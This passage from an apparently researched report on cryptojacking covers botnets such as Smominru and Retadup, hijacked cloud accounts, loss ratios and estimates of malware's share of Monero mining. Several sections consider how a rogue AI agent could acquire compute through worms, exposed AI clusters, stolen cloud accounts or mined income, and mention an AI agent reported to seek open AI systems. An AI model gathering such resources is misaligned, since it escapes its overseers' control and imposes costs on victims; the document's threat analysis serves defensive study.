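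The fall in Monero's price accounts for only a little more than half of the drop in Smominru's income, though Sophos gave it as the main cause. CybersecAsia's *New features of MyKings cryptominer set to wreak havoc next year* puts the botnet's daily earnings in late 2019 at about 5 XMR, roughly a fifth of what it mined per day in early 2018, and each coin was worth about a sixth as much. Sophos also repeated a lifetime total of about 9,000 XMR, which is probably out of date because it almost exactly matches Proofpoint's figure from nearly two years earlier.

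Pool records give another estimate of how much botnets earned per victim. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets of another campaign, a pool operator told them how many internet addresses had mined for two of the wallets. One wallet had received 362.6 XMR from 5,352 addresses and the other 1,283.7 XMR from 8,099. That comes to 0.07 and 0.16 XMR per address over the wallets' whole lives, or about $4 and $9 at the study's average price. Both figures are several times the 0.017 XMR per machine that Smominru had earned by early 2018.

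Each machine yields so little that an operator needs thousands of them to earn more than a modest income. The Register's *Good news, everyone* (2018) mentions a criminal who made $85 a day by installing miners through a ready-made attack kit. By the Talos estimate, that took about 340 average computers.

### Why the infections lasted

EternalBlue still worked more than two years after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploits. In August 2019, 85% of Smominru's new victims ran Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008, old systems for which a working version of the exploit was freely available. The victims included American universities, medical firms and cyber security companies, and one Italian healthcare provider had 65 infected machines.

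Guardicore also found that the worm had reinfected a quarter of its victims. These victims had removed the miner but left the security hole open, and with thousands of infected machines scanning the internet, another attack would soon follow. Botnet operators who closed the hole after breaking in did so for their own benefit, and removing their malware might also remove the protection.

Many owners had no reason to look for a miner. The Register pointed out that higher processor load is almost the only sign a user will see, and Biasini and colleagues doubted that anyone reading email or browsing the web would notice. Mining software lets the operator limit its processor use, so a thief willing to mine more slowly can leave the computer fast enough to avoid complaints. A miner without such a limit can draw attention, as WannaMine did when it overloaded a client's systems and the client called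 in CrowdStrike.

Even when a mining infection caused visible symptoms, victims could mistake the cause. Adylkuzz blocked the file-sharing service on infected machines, which cut them off from shared folders. Several large organisations blamed such trouble on WannaCry, but Proofpoint suspected Adylkuzz because nobody had received a ransom note.

Retadup's victims noticed signs of infection. The worm spread by placing shortcuts disguised as the user's own folders on connected drives. The five most popular YouTube guides to removing it, in Spanish and other languages, had more than 250,000 views in total. The guides covered only the older variants, whose file names a victim could search for. Over 85% of the infected computers had no antivirus software beyond what came with Windows.

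### What takedowns achieved

Proofpoint and its partners tried to disrupt Smominru in January 2018. Besides setting up the sinkhole, they asked MineXMR, the mining pool Smominru used, to ban the botnet's wallet, which it did after several days. The company hosting the botnet's command servers never replied to Proofpoint. The operators registered new domains, opened a new wallet at the same pool and recovered two thirds of their earlier hash rate. Nineteen months later, Smominru was infecting thousands of machines a day.

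The action against Retadup was far more effective. Avast found a flaw in how the malware communicated with its command server. Anyone who controlled the server could make the malware delete itself, without running any new code on the victims' computers. The command infrastructure was mostly hosted in France, so Avast took the idea to the French Gendarmerie, whose investigators obtained a copy of the server's disk while prosecutors considered the plan. Avast and the Gendarmerie had to work quietly, because if the operators had noticed, they could have sent ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers as a last way of making money.

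In July 2019 the Gendarmerie replaced the server with one that sent the self-destruct response. Several thousand machines connected to it in the first second. The FBI shut down the parts of the network in the United States, and by 8 July the operators had lost control of the botnet. The number of disinfected machines reached 850,000 on 19 August, according to TechSpot's *Avast and French police stop cryptomining worm, disinfect 850,000 computers*, which also reported that nobody had been arrested.

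The takedown of Retadup is hard to repeat because it depended on a central server, a cooperative jurisdiction and a mistake by the operators. Other botnets have eliminated the central server. Bukhteyev (2021) reported in *Phorpiex botnet is back with a new Twizt* that Phorpiex, a botnet known for mining among other crimes, had returned that year with a variant that could work without command servers.

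By then, the operators of both Phorpiex and Smominru had found a more profitable use for their machines than mining. Their malware detected when a user copied a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with one of the operators' own, so that the victim's next payment went to them. Phorpiex's operators stole almost half a million dollars in a year from 969 transactions. Gen Digital's *The King is Dead, Long Live MyKings!* traced more than $24.7 million through wallets linked to Smominru, although some of that money came from mining and some may have come from other crimes. Mining at $300 a day would have taken more than two centuries to earn that much.

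### From office servers to AI clusters

The same methods work on any server that accepts commands from strangers. At the end of December 2017, attackers began exploiting flaws in Oracle WebLogic, software that companies use to run business applications. Soon afterwards, Biasini and colleagues saw one attacker's hash rate pass 500,000 hashes per second, equivalent to about 4,000 average computers. The rate had dropped to 350,000 by the time they published, so operators like this one have to keep finding new machines to maintain their hash rate.

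Cloud software has made spreading miners easier. Many companies now run their programs in containers, packages that hold a program with everything it needs, and use a control program to start the containers on whichever machines have room. If a company leaves the control program open to the internet, an intruder can submit a container with a miner inside, and the company's own system will distribute it. The intruder doesn't need an exploit like EternalBlue.

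Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI and data-science work over a cluster of machines, has the same weakness. Its interface for submitting jobs doesn't require a password. Security researchers regard this as a flaw, but Ray's developers disagree because they intend Ray for closed networks. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described attackers turning exposed Ray clusters into a self-replicating botnet. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread their miner across clusters of NVIDIA graphics processors, according to a summary by Cloudflare (2025).

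When Lumelsky and Elbaz's company, Oligo Security, first reported such attacks in March 2024, it had seen a few thousand Ray servers open to the internet. By late 2025 there were more than 230,000, according to a figure quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, though presumably far fewer were infected. The AI agent that Symantec described in October 2026 also looked for open AI systems.

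### What a worm could gather for an AI agent

A worm could supply a rogue agent with machines as quickly as it supplied miners, but most of them would be of little use for running a large model. A mining pool can combine the work of tens of thousands of weak computers, whereas a large model needs a few powerful ones. Guardicore found that most of Smominru's 90,000 victims in August 2019 were small servers with one to four cores, and just over 200 had more than eight. An agent that controlled the same machines could run small models slowly on many of them, but would need other hardware to run a large one.

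Exposed AI clusters are the obvious place for a rogue agent to look for compute, but miners are already there. The agent would have to compete with software written to delete rivals and block later intruders. A miner that kills any process using the processor heavily could shut down a stolen model as easily as another miner. The agent could also remove miners, and would have more reason to, since it would try to use all of a large machine, while a miner can profit from any part of one.

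A rogue AI would not need a new exploit to start spreading this way. In 2019, the Smominru botnet was still infecting thousands of machines a day with an exploit that had been public for over two years, and a quarter of its victims had removed it once and been reinfected.

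## Hijacked cloud accounts and what mining cost their owners

A worm can take over only vulnerable machines that already exist, but a thief who gets into someone's cloud account can rent new machines, which the provider starts within minutes and charges to the account's owner. The account's quota limits how many processor cores the thief can run at once. Providers set quotas region by region, so a thief who has used up one region's quota can move on to the next.

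Most legitimate miners prefer graphics processors (GPUs) because mining on them earns more. According to Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups*, the cloud's scale can also make mining on ordinary processors profitable, at least for people who don't pay for the machines.

### How intruders get in

Many cloud thieves still infect machines that a customer is already renting. Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021) covers 50 recently compromised instances (rented virtual machines), and intruders had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of them. In 58% of the cases where Google could reconstruct the timing, the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, so the attackers must have automated the process. Intruders broke into one instance 30 minutes after its owner put it online, and into 40% within eight hours.

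The sample is small and may overstate mining's share, because a miner running a processor at full capacity is easier to notice than someone copying files. By contrast, intruders were after data in 73% of the cloud incidents that Google's Mandiant consultants investigated in the second half of 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). Those cases probably understate mining's share, since companies have more reason to hire consultants over stolen data than over a miner.

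Google attributed only 4% of the 50 compromises to leaked credentials, against 48% to weak or missing passwords and 26% to flaws in customer-installed software. Microsoft, in its 2023 report on cloud cryptojacking, suspected that leaked credentials were the most common route. The two companies studied different kinds of theft. Google counted single machines, and a server's password usually gives control of that server alone. Microsoft investigated hijacked accounts, whose credentials let a thief start more machines. Nearly all of those accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password.

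Attackers have since come to rely more on software flaws, which accounted for 44.5% of break-ins on Google's cloud in the second half of 2025, ahead of weak or missing credentials at 27.2%. Some attackers were installing miners about 48 hours after the disclosure of a flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites.

### From one login to thousands of machines

To rent new machines, a thief needs the login of a user who can create them or grant permission to do so. The thief then checks the account's quota. According to Microsoft, many thieves use the existing quota because the provider's staff review requests for a larger one, which makes asking risky. Others obtained an increase up to a month before they started any machines.

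Thieves then work fast, because they can mine only until somebody notices. In one attack Microsoft charted, the thief went through region after region in several hijacked accounts and finished within three hours. Thieves favoured NVIDIA's GPUs. In February 2023 an A100, the best available, made 175 million guesses a second when mining an offshoot of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, seven times as many as the cheaper T4. The attacks Microsoft observed ran up more than $300,000 in fees, but Microsoft did not say how much the thieves earned.

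A campaign that began on 2 November 2025 was even faster. Amazon's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a thief who used stolen credentials with broad powers and had miners running within ten minutes. After checking quotas and permissions, the thief created 14 groups of machines. Each group had a target of 20 machines and could grow to 999, so a single account could in principle have run almost 14,000, though its quota would normally have stopped it far short of that. The thief also turned on a setting that prevents accidental deletion, which owners had to turn off before they could delete the miners.

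Some of these groups requested GPUs and machine-learning chips, which an AI agent could use too. Quotas would hinder such an agent more than they hinder a miner, because a miner can fall back on ordinary processors. The default quota for GPU machines in the machine-learning service of Microsoft's Azure cloud is zero, according to *Cloud shadows*, a post on a Microsoft security blog (Pranavahebbar, 2025). An intruder who needs GPUs there must find an account whose owner has already obtained them, or get Microsoft to approve a request for them.

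The same post describes an intruder who began hijacking student and pay-as-you-go accounts in June 2025 and requested a quota of 960 cores. The intruder wanted the machines mainly for guessing passwords and sending spam, and kept each one for a few hours to two days. Stolen cloud machines can therefore be useful for purposes other than mining, even if the thief keeps them for less than a day.

### Two arrests in Ukraine and a miner on an AI gateway

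According to Europol (2024), police in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv arrested a 29-year-old on 9 January 2024 on suspicion of mining more than $2 million worth of cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts. OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) reports that he allegedly broke into 1,500 accounts with his own password-guessing software. He had been active since 2021 and created over a million virtual computers, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminal behind multi-million-dollar cryptojacking operation arrested in Ukraine* (2024). That is about two dollars per virtual computer, so most of them probably ran only briefly. The cloud provider took the case to Europol in January 2023. Europol mentioned "huge cloud bills" but gave no total.

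In a second Ukrainian case, from 2025, police accused a man from Poltava of breaking into more than 5,000 customer accounts at a hosting company and starting virtual machines there to mine cryptocurrency. The Record reported that police put the company's loss at $4.5 million, or about $900 per account. Police did not disclose the man's earnings, according to ITC.ua's *Hacked 5000 hosting clients and caused $4.5 million damage*.

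Mining software has also turned up on machines that companies use to reach AI models. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a case that the security company Darktrace detected on 12 June 2026. The infected server was apparently an AI gateway, which passes requests from a company's applications to AI models. It had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. The server accepted connections from anywhere on the internet and had received many that looked like attempts to guess a password, though Darktrace could not confirm that the intruder got in that way. The server downloaded a 3.4-megabyte file containing a Monero miner and was contacting a mining pool within minutes.

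The intruder had reached a machine with access to expensive AI models but, as far as Darktrace could see, used it only to mine cryptocurrency. The next day, someone used the key of another user at the same company to try to list and run Bedrock models. Those attempts failed, and Darktrace found too little evidence to link them to the mining. Attackers who succeed in running the models can run up a bill without starting any machines.

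### Accounts that thieves opened themselves

A thief can also open a new account and never pay for it. Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained the personal data of 70 people on the dark web, including Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. The Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024) reports that Ho took control of Merrill's online credit card accounts and impersonated him by email. Between November 2017 and March 2018, Ho obtained $5.4 million worth of cloud services from AWS and Google and used them for mining. He charged about seven million Singapore dollars, most of the total, to Merrill's American Express card, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022). A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

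Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III, from Nebraska, used his own companies, including one called MultiMillionaire LLC, to register numerous accounts with two cloud providers. He told one that he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students, and persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and let him defer his payments, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). When they asked about his unusual usage and growing debts, he put them off.

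Parks took more than $3.5 million worth of computing and used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether (Ethereum's currency), Litecoin and Monero. In August 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*.

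Thieves can open free trials without a victim's card or credit, but each trial provides very little computing, so they open them in bulk. Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig found a group they named Purpleurchin using more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, three services for software developers. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, which carries Sysdig's findings, estimates that each GitHub account cost the provider $15 a month and each Heroku or Buddy account $7 to $10. At those rates, the known accounts would have cost the three companies between $21,000 and $29,000 a month.

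Sysdig calculated that mining one Monero coin this way would cost providers more than $100,000. The coin was then worth about $150, according to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*, so all those accounts together would have taken three to five months to earn that much. Purpleurchin wasn't mining Monero at the time, and such a poor return suggests that the group was testing its methods or had some other purpose.

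*Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes miners who signed up for free online courses because the courses included access to Google's AI development platform. In 2021 Google caught fraudsters using free trials and start-up credits for fake companies to inflate view counts on YouTube. When Google intervened, the fraudsters quickly moved to another of its free programmes.

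### The loss ratio

To derive the loss ratio (the victim's cost over the thief's income) for mining, a single machine is enough. Suppose that the machine costs the victim c dollars a day and makes h guesses a second, out of H for the whole network. It then earns the fraction h/H of the B coins that the network pays out each day. If a coin sells for P dollars, the loss ratio is

c ÷ (h/H × B × P)

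The ratio of the owner's cloud bill to the thief's mining revenue doesn't depend on the number of machines or the length of the theft. It rises when the coin's price falls or when other miners join the network. It is lower for machines that mine efficiently for their price. At ordinary cloud prices it should stay above one, because if it fell below one, anybody could rent machines and mine at a profit, and the new miners would push it up again. Europol and Microsoft both observe that mining on paid-for cloud machines loses money.

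The best-known estimate comes from another Sysdig study, *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022). It covers TeamTNT, probably one person, who had been infecting cloud servers since late 2019. Sysdig traced about $8,100 worth of Monero to TeamTNT's wallets and estimated that the mining cost victims $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined.

| Case | How the thief got the computing | Victims' cost | Thief's income | Loss ratio |
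|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | Accounts under stolen identities | $5.4 million | No figure | |
| Parks, 2021 | Accounts he didn't pay for | Over $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | About 3.5 |
| TeamTNT, estimate from 2022 | Infected cloud servers | $430,000 | $8,100 | 53 |
| Purpleurchin, if it had mined Monero | Free accounts | Over $100,000 per coin | About $150 per coin | Over 660 |
| Attacks that Microsoft observed, 2023 | Hijacked accounts | Over $300,000 | No figure | |
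| Mykolaiv suspect, 2021–24 | 1,500 hijacked accounts | No figure | About $2 million | |
| Poltava suspect, 2025 | Over 5,000 hijacked accounts | $4.5 million | No figure | |

The Parks ratio is based on sums established in a criminal case, while the other two are based on Sysdig's estimates of what the computing would have cost.

### How Sysdig arrived at $53

Sysdig had no victim's bill, so it estimated the cost by mining Monero on various AWS machines. The median rental charge in its tests was about $11,000 per coin. Larger machines mined faster but cost proportionately more. Sysdig then multiplied the median by the roughly 40 coins it had traced to TeamTNT. The group surely had other wallets, but including them wouldn't change the ratio of victims' costs to TeamTNT's income, since each extra coin adds to both.

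The ratio depends heavily on the coin's price. Lang valued the coins at the price of about April 2022, which the totals imply was just over $200. If mining a coin still cost $11,000, the ratio would be 73 at the $150 price used in the Purpleurchin estimate and 27 at the $400 that Monero reached in January 2018. The size of the network matters as much. Sysdig measured the cost of mining a coin in 2022, but TeamTNT may have mined some of its coins in earlier years, when the same machine would have earned a different amount.

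Lang mentions no discounts, so the $11,000 presumably reflects AWS's standard prices. Large customers often negotiate lower prices, and providers sell spare capacity at a discount if they can take it back at short notice. The thief in AWS's 2025 case used both spare capacity and machines billed at the normal rate. For a victim who paid half the standard price, Sysdig's method would give a ratio of about 27.

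A bigger problem is that TeamTNT mostly infected servers and containers that its victims were already running, reportedly more than 10,000 of them. Customers usually rent a server at a fixed hourly rate, however hard its processor works, so a miner on an existing server adds nothing to the bill unless the system responds to the load by starting more machines. Sysdig thought TeamTNT would want to use stolen credentials to start new servers, but didn't show that the group had done so on any scale. The $430,000 is therefore best understood as the rental value of the computing TeamTNT used, and the victims probably paid much less than that in extra charges.

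The $53 figure is plausible as an estimate of rental value, though. The desktop processor from the first section would earn about 48 cents a day at June 2026 prices, or two cents an hour. If a cloud provider charged between 50 cents and a dollar an hour for a comparable machine, the rental charge would be 25 to 50 times what the machine earned.

### Why the ratio was so much lower for Parks

Parks mined Ether as well as Monero, and in 2021 people still mined Ether on GPUs. The Justice Department doesn't say which machines he used, but he had persuaded the providers to give him more than an ordinary customer would get, possibly including GPUs. Microsoft considers GPUs far more effective for mining than any ordinary cloud processor. Lang explains that mining on GPUs would be more lucrative, but cryptojackers settle for Monero because most cloud servers have no GPU.

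Parks also mined during a boom in cryptocurrency prices, so each hour of stolen computing brought in more money. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, so a thief who copied his scheme today would have to mine something less profitable. The ratio of 3.5 is therefore close to the best a cloud miner could do in unusually good conditions.

Neither ratio is reliable for estimating missing figures in other cases, because the two give very different results. The Mykolaiv suspect's earnings of $2 million would imply a loss of $7 million at Parks's ratio and $106 million at Sysdig's. The $4.5 million loss in the Poltava case would imply earnings of $1.3 million at Parks's ratio and $85,000 at Sysdig's.

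The ratio would also be a poor guide to the damage from an AI agent that ran itself on stolen machines. The agent's nearest equivalent to a miner's income would be the rent it avoided paying, which is roughly what the victim is charged, so the ratio would be about one. An agent could use most of the value it takes, whereas a miner wastes nearly all of it. In Sysdig's tests, mining one Monero coin cost $11,000. At an assumed $4 an hour for each H200 GPU, that would rent eight GPUs for two weeks, enough to run Mistral's largest open-weight model for that time.

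### What a miner costs on an office computer

The owner of an infected office computer has already bought the hardware, so mining adds only the cost of electricity and wear. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the same desktop processor uses 29 cents' worth of electricity a day, for a loss ratio of 0.6. At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the ratio is 1.8.

Wear is harder to estimate. If constant mining shortened the life of a $1,000 computer from five years to four, the owner would lose an extra 14 cents a day. This would raise the ratio to 0.9 with cheap electricity and 2.1 with expensive electricity, close to the range for visitors to Coinhive's sites in 2018.

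Cloud mining looks much more wasteful than mining on office computers because the rental price includes the hardware, the building, the staff and the provider's profit. An office computer's owner pays for the hardware whether or not anybody mines on it.

### Cash, lost capacity and clean-up

The loss figures in these cases combine different kinds of cost. When a thief starts new machines on a hijacked account, the owner owes money for them unless the provider agrees to cancel the bill. The charges on Merrill's card were also money owed, as is the cost of the extra electricity that an infected office computer uses.

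A miner on a server the victim already rents mainly takes away capacity, so the company's own programs run more slowly or it has to rent more machines. Trend Micro's *A Floating Battleground* describes cloud machines that owners leave running after they stop needing them, and a miner on one of those takes nothing the owner was using. Using up an account's quota can do more harm, because the owner may then be unable to start machines the business needs. Microsoft warns that this could interrupt a company's services.

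Parks's providers probably also lost mostly capacity. The $3.5 million is the value of the services he took, but the providers themselves spent money on electricity, wear and support. They lost the full price only if the machines he used would otherwise have gone to paying customers. The same is true of free accounts, except that Sysdig's estimate for those was meant to reflect the provider's cost.

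None of the published totals lists the cost of clean-up separately. After an attack like the one in November 2025, a company has to find the miners in every region and service, remove the deletion protection, replace the stolen credentials and check for new users the thief created. Some thieves make this harder by transferring the victim's subscription, the unit through which Azure bills its customers, to another organisation's directory. Microsoft's investigators found that part of the activity log then ends up in that directory, so the victim may struggle to reconstruct what happened.

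Cleanup costs about the same whether the miner has run for a day or a month, so it matters most in small thefts. If a technician charges $50 to clean the office desktop, the fee exceeds three months of the machine's mining income. For a month-long infection, it raises the loss ratio from 0.9 to 4.4. On a hijacked cloud account with a $300,000 bill, even a hundred hours of work at the same hourly rate would add less than 2%.

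## How much cryptojackers earned, and their share of Monero

Most of the cloud cases lack a figure for the thief's income, because Monero's ledger conceals who received which coins. Mining pools' records are more useful, because a miner has to tell its pool which wallet to credit, and many pools show anyone who enters a wallet's address how much it has been paid. In 2018 and 2019, two teams used these records to estimate what mining malware had earned. Both estimated that it had mined between 4% and 5% of all the Monero in existence, but their dollar totals ranged from $58 million to $175 million.

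### From a malware file to a dollar total

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil started with about 4.5 million files from services that collect suspected malware, dating from 2007 to 2019. They generally kept a file only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it, and they excluded unmodified copies of mining programs that also have legitimate uses. This left about 1.2 million files. Roughly a million were miners, and the rest were supporting programs, such as those that download a miner.

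The researchers could read a wallet address directly in some of the files. They ran others in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing malware, and got the address from the miner's login to the pool. They found 16,050 wallets and other identifiers, such as email addresses. They looked up every wallet at all the main pools that publish payments, and repeated the queries for ten months to track new income.

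They then grouped files into the same campaign if, for example, the files paid the same wallet, came from the same downloader or used the same proxy, a server that combines the work of many infected machines before passing it to a pool. The researchers left out 14 donation wallets, through which the developers of mining software receive a small share of their users' work. They valued each payment at Monero's price on the day the pool made it, or at an average of $54 per coin if the pool gave no dates.

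The earlier estimate, Palo Alto Networks' *The Rise of the Cryptocurrency Miners* from June 2018, used a simpler method. Josh Grunzweig, a researcher at the company, extracted 2,341 Monero wallet addresses from about 629,000 files, added up what the pools had paid to them, and multiplied the total by a single price of $180 per coin.

### Two counts of many of the same coins

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found payments to 2,235 campaigns, which had mined 740,927 XMR by April 2019. This was 4.37% of the Monero in circulation, though they put it at "over 4.4%" in the paper's abstract. In the final version, they valued the coins at $58 million, or just over $1 million a month. Malware that mined Bitcoin had earned less than $5,000 at the pools they could check.

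Grunzweig counted 798,613 XMR, roughly 5% of the Monero then in circulation, and valued it at about $144 million. Only 1,278 of the 2,341 wallets (55%) had received 0.01 XMR or more. The others probably came from malware that had failed to spread, or from attackers who used pools he hadn't queried.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil obtained 628,915 of their files from Palo Alto Networks, and nine of the ten highest-earning wallets are the same in both studies. The second study therefore doesn't independently confirm the first, and adding the two totals would count many coins twice.

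The later study found fewer coins even though it examined more files. The total ever paid to a wallet can't fall, yet the later study records about 11,700 XMR less for the three richest wallets. The two teams probably queried different pools, or a pool closed or deleted old records between the studies. Leaving out donation wallets may explain some of the remaining gap.

Grunzweig also measured how fast the wallets were mining at the time. Their combined rate was 19.5 million hashes a second, which he estimated was about 2% of the whole network and worth $30,443 a day. The 2% is probably too low. Coinhive mined 1.18% of the blocks at about the same time with 5.5 to 5.8 million hashes a second, so 19.5 million should have mined about 4%. Grunzweig's daily income figure also fits the higher share. Coinhive was mining about 45 XMR a day, and at the same rate per hash the malware would have mined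 about 157 XMR, worth about $28,000 at $180 each.

### Why the dollar totals differ so much

The choice of price accounts for nearly all of the difference between $58 million and $144 million. The table applies the same prices to both sets of coins.

| Price per coin | Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's 740,927 XMR | Palo Alto Networks' 798,613 XMR |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the pools paid, about $78 on average | $58 million | About $63 million, if the average was the same |
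| About $55, January 2019 | $41 million | $44 million |
| $180, Grunzweig's main price | $133 million | $144 million |
| $220, used elsewhere in his article | $163 million | $176 million |
| $347, November 2025 | $257 million | $277 million |

The January 2019 price comes from CoinDesk's *Crypto Mining Malware Has Netted Nearly 5% of All Monero, Says Research* (2019), which covered an early version of the academic study. That version valued about 720,000 XMR at $57 million, but the coins were worth almost $40 million when the article appeared. The November 2025 price comes from *KATREUS Miner*, an analysis of a newer mining program by the security company Flare.

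Grunzweig's conclusion gives a total of $175 million, which doesn't match the $144 million earlier in the same article. He seems to have used two different Monero prices, because another passage values 575 XMR at $126,500, or $220 per coin. SecurityWeek repeated both totals.

One wallet had received about 32,886 XMR in both studies. Grunzweig valued its coins at $5.9 million, while Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil valued them at $52,830 because the pools had paid out most of them when Monero cost a dollar or two. Three other wallets in the top ten had a similar history. Together, the four wallets accounted for about 14% of the coins in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study but only 0.3% of their dollar value.

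Neither method shows what the thieves received. The price on the day of payment is right for someone who sold immediately, but someone who mined at $2 and waited until January 2018 could have sold at $400. Nobody knows when these criminals sold their coins, or whether they did. The coin totals are therefore more reliable, although they give a lot of weight to the early years, when a wallet could collect thousands of coins worth very little.

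### A few campaigns took most of the income

The ten largest campaigns mined 441,305 XMR, about 60% of the academic total, and earned $38 million. One of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined 163,756 XMR from June 2016 onwards, worth about $20 million. That is 22% of the coins mined by all campaigns and about a third of the money. The 2,225 campaigns outside the top ten earned about $9,000 each on average.

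| Monero mined | Campaigns (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil) | Wallets (Palo Alto Networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 XMR | 15 | 16 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 53 | 83 |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 154 | 145 |
| Under 100 XMR | 2,013 | 2,097 |

The academic paper's text says that 99% of campaigns earned less than 100 XMR, but its table gives 2,013 out of 2,235, which is 90%.

Grouping the files wrongly could have exaggerated this concentration. If two criminals rented the same botnet and the researchers didn't recognise it as a rental service, both criminals' files could have ended up in one campaign. But the individual wallets, which need no grouping, show nearly the same concentration. The ten richest wallets received 55% of the coins in the academic study and 49% in Grunzweig's.

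Eight of the 15 campaigns that mined over 10,000 XMR ran for at least four years, whereas 70% of those that mined under 100 XMR lasted less than a year. Seven of the 15 started in 2014, Monero's first year, when there was less competition for each block. The number of files is a poor predictor of income, since one campaign with only six known files mined 23,300 XMR while another with about 12,000 files wasn't in the top ten.

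If an AI agent mined Monero to pay for its own computing, earnings like these would limit how much it could buy. At the $4 an hour per GPU assumed earlier, Freebuf earned enough in the nearly three years it had been running to rent about 25 servers with eight H200s each for that whole period. The average campaign outside the top ten earned enough to rent one such server for 12 days.

### What the counts miss and what they overstate

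The largest known gap in the total is income from MinerGate, all of which is missing because the pool doesn't publish what it pays. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 4,980 email addresses that malware used to log in there, about twice the number of campaigns for which they had a Monero wallet. Some of this income wasn't in Monero, because MinerGate supports several currencies.

Criminals can also avoid public pools by mining alone or using P2Pool, a pool without a central operator, according to *Cryptominers’ Anatomy*, a series on mining malware by the internet infrastructure company Akamai. A search of the main public pools can miss income from either method. Criminals on underground forums also recommended private pools to each other, though Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil saw few files that used one.

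A proxy can hide the wallet itself. In the second part of the Akamai series, Dahan (2025) describes a campaign, active since April 2022, whose malware contained only the address of a proxy. He worked out which pool the proxy used, but without the wallet he couldn't estimate the campaign's income. In the academic study, three of the 15 most successful campaigns used a proxy, compared with 2.6% of the least successful. If that pattern holds for campaigns the researchers couldn't see, the income estimates may leave out some very large earners.

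Malware that antivirus products don't recognise, or that shows no malicious behaviour in a sandbox, also lowers the estimate. But researchers need only one file to identify a wallet, and the pool then reports everything the wallet has earned there, so they miss income only when they find none of the files that pay a particular wallet. Both studies also exclude mining in browsers, so Coinhive's income would be additional.

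Other errors push the estimates up. A criminal might use the same wallet for honest mining on a personal computer, and the pool's total would include those coins. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil consider this unlikely but had no way to check. An overlooked donation wallet could inflate the total more, since it would add money that honest miners had given to a software developer. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil looked for wallets that appeared alongside many different criminals' wallets, which is typical of donations, and found none beyond the 14 they had excluded. Grunzweig doesn't mention excluding any, so his total is more likely to contain this error.

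The omissions probably outweigh these errors, and the academic paper presents its result as a lower bound. Such lower bounds can rise substantially. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), which adds up payments to known criminal addresses for all kinds of crime, raised its total for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, largely by identifying more addresses.

All of these figures are revenue, before the criminals' costs. *Lattice* (2026), a design paper for a new cryptocurrency, puts the upkeep of a million-machine mining botnet at $50,000 to $200,000 a month, but doesn't explain the estimate. If upkeep is proportional to a botnet's size, it would have taken 10% to 41% of Smominru's income in early 2018, and 24% to 98% by December 2019, when the botnet earned $300 a day.

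Mining earned far less than ransomware, even before subtracting costs. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced $59.7 million to just three ransomware families (Netwalker, Conti and REvil), slightly more than the total Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found for all 2,235 mining campaigns.

### Estimates since 2019

No later estimate has the same coverage. The closest in method is *Robbery on DevOps* (2022), in which Li, Liu and colleagues studied criminals mining on services that automatically build and test programmers' code. They recovered 104 wallet addresses and estimated that the mining earned over $20,000 a month. That is about a fiftieth of the monthly average in the 2019 study, but the estimate covers only one kind of victim.

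For *The state of cryptojacking in the first three quarters of 2022* (2022), the security company Kaspersky extracted wallets from malware detected that September. Nearly half of the samples mined Monero, whose payments Kaspersky couldn't trace. The Bitcoin wallets it could follow received an average of 0.08 Bitcoin a month, worth about $1,600. Kaspersky couldn't separate mining income from other payments. Ordinary computers can barely mine Bitcoin, so much of this money may have come from other crimes or from services that pay miners of other coins in Bitcoin.

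The only other figures are for single campaigns. Cisco's researchers estimated that Prometei, a botnet of thousands of computers, had earned about $5,000 in four months (CoinDesk 2020). The most successful campaign that Dahan describes had been running since 2018 and had mined at least 1,702 XMR by March 2025, worth about $280,000 at the time. It made 5.6 million hashes a second, about as many as Coinhive did in mid-2018, but the Monero network has grown so much since then that this would have been only about 0.1% of its total in November 2025. Another campaign had earned 1.158 XMR, or about $180, after at least four months.

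*Lattice* asserts that botnets have never exceeded about 2% to 5% of Monero's hash rate. That range fits the measurements from 2018, but the paper includes no newer ones. Monero changed its mining algorithm in November 2019, after both wallet studies had finished, so malware's current share of Monero mining is unknown.

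## How coin prices and mining algorithms set the volume of theft

Nobody knows malware's present share of Monero mining, but the most it could earn is easy to work out, because the network issues the same number of coins each day however many machines compete for them. A thief's daily income is

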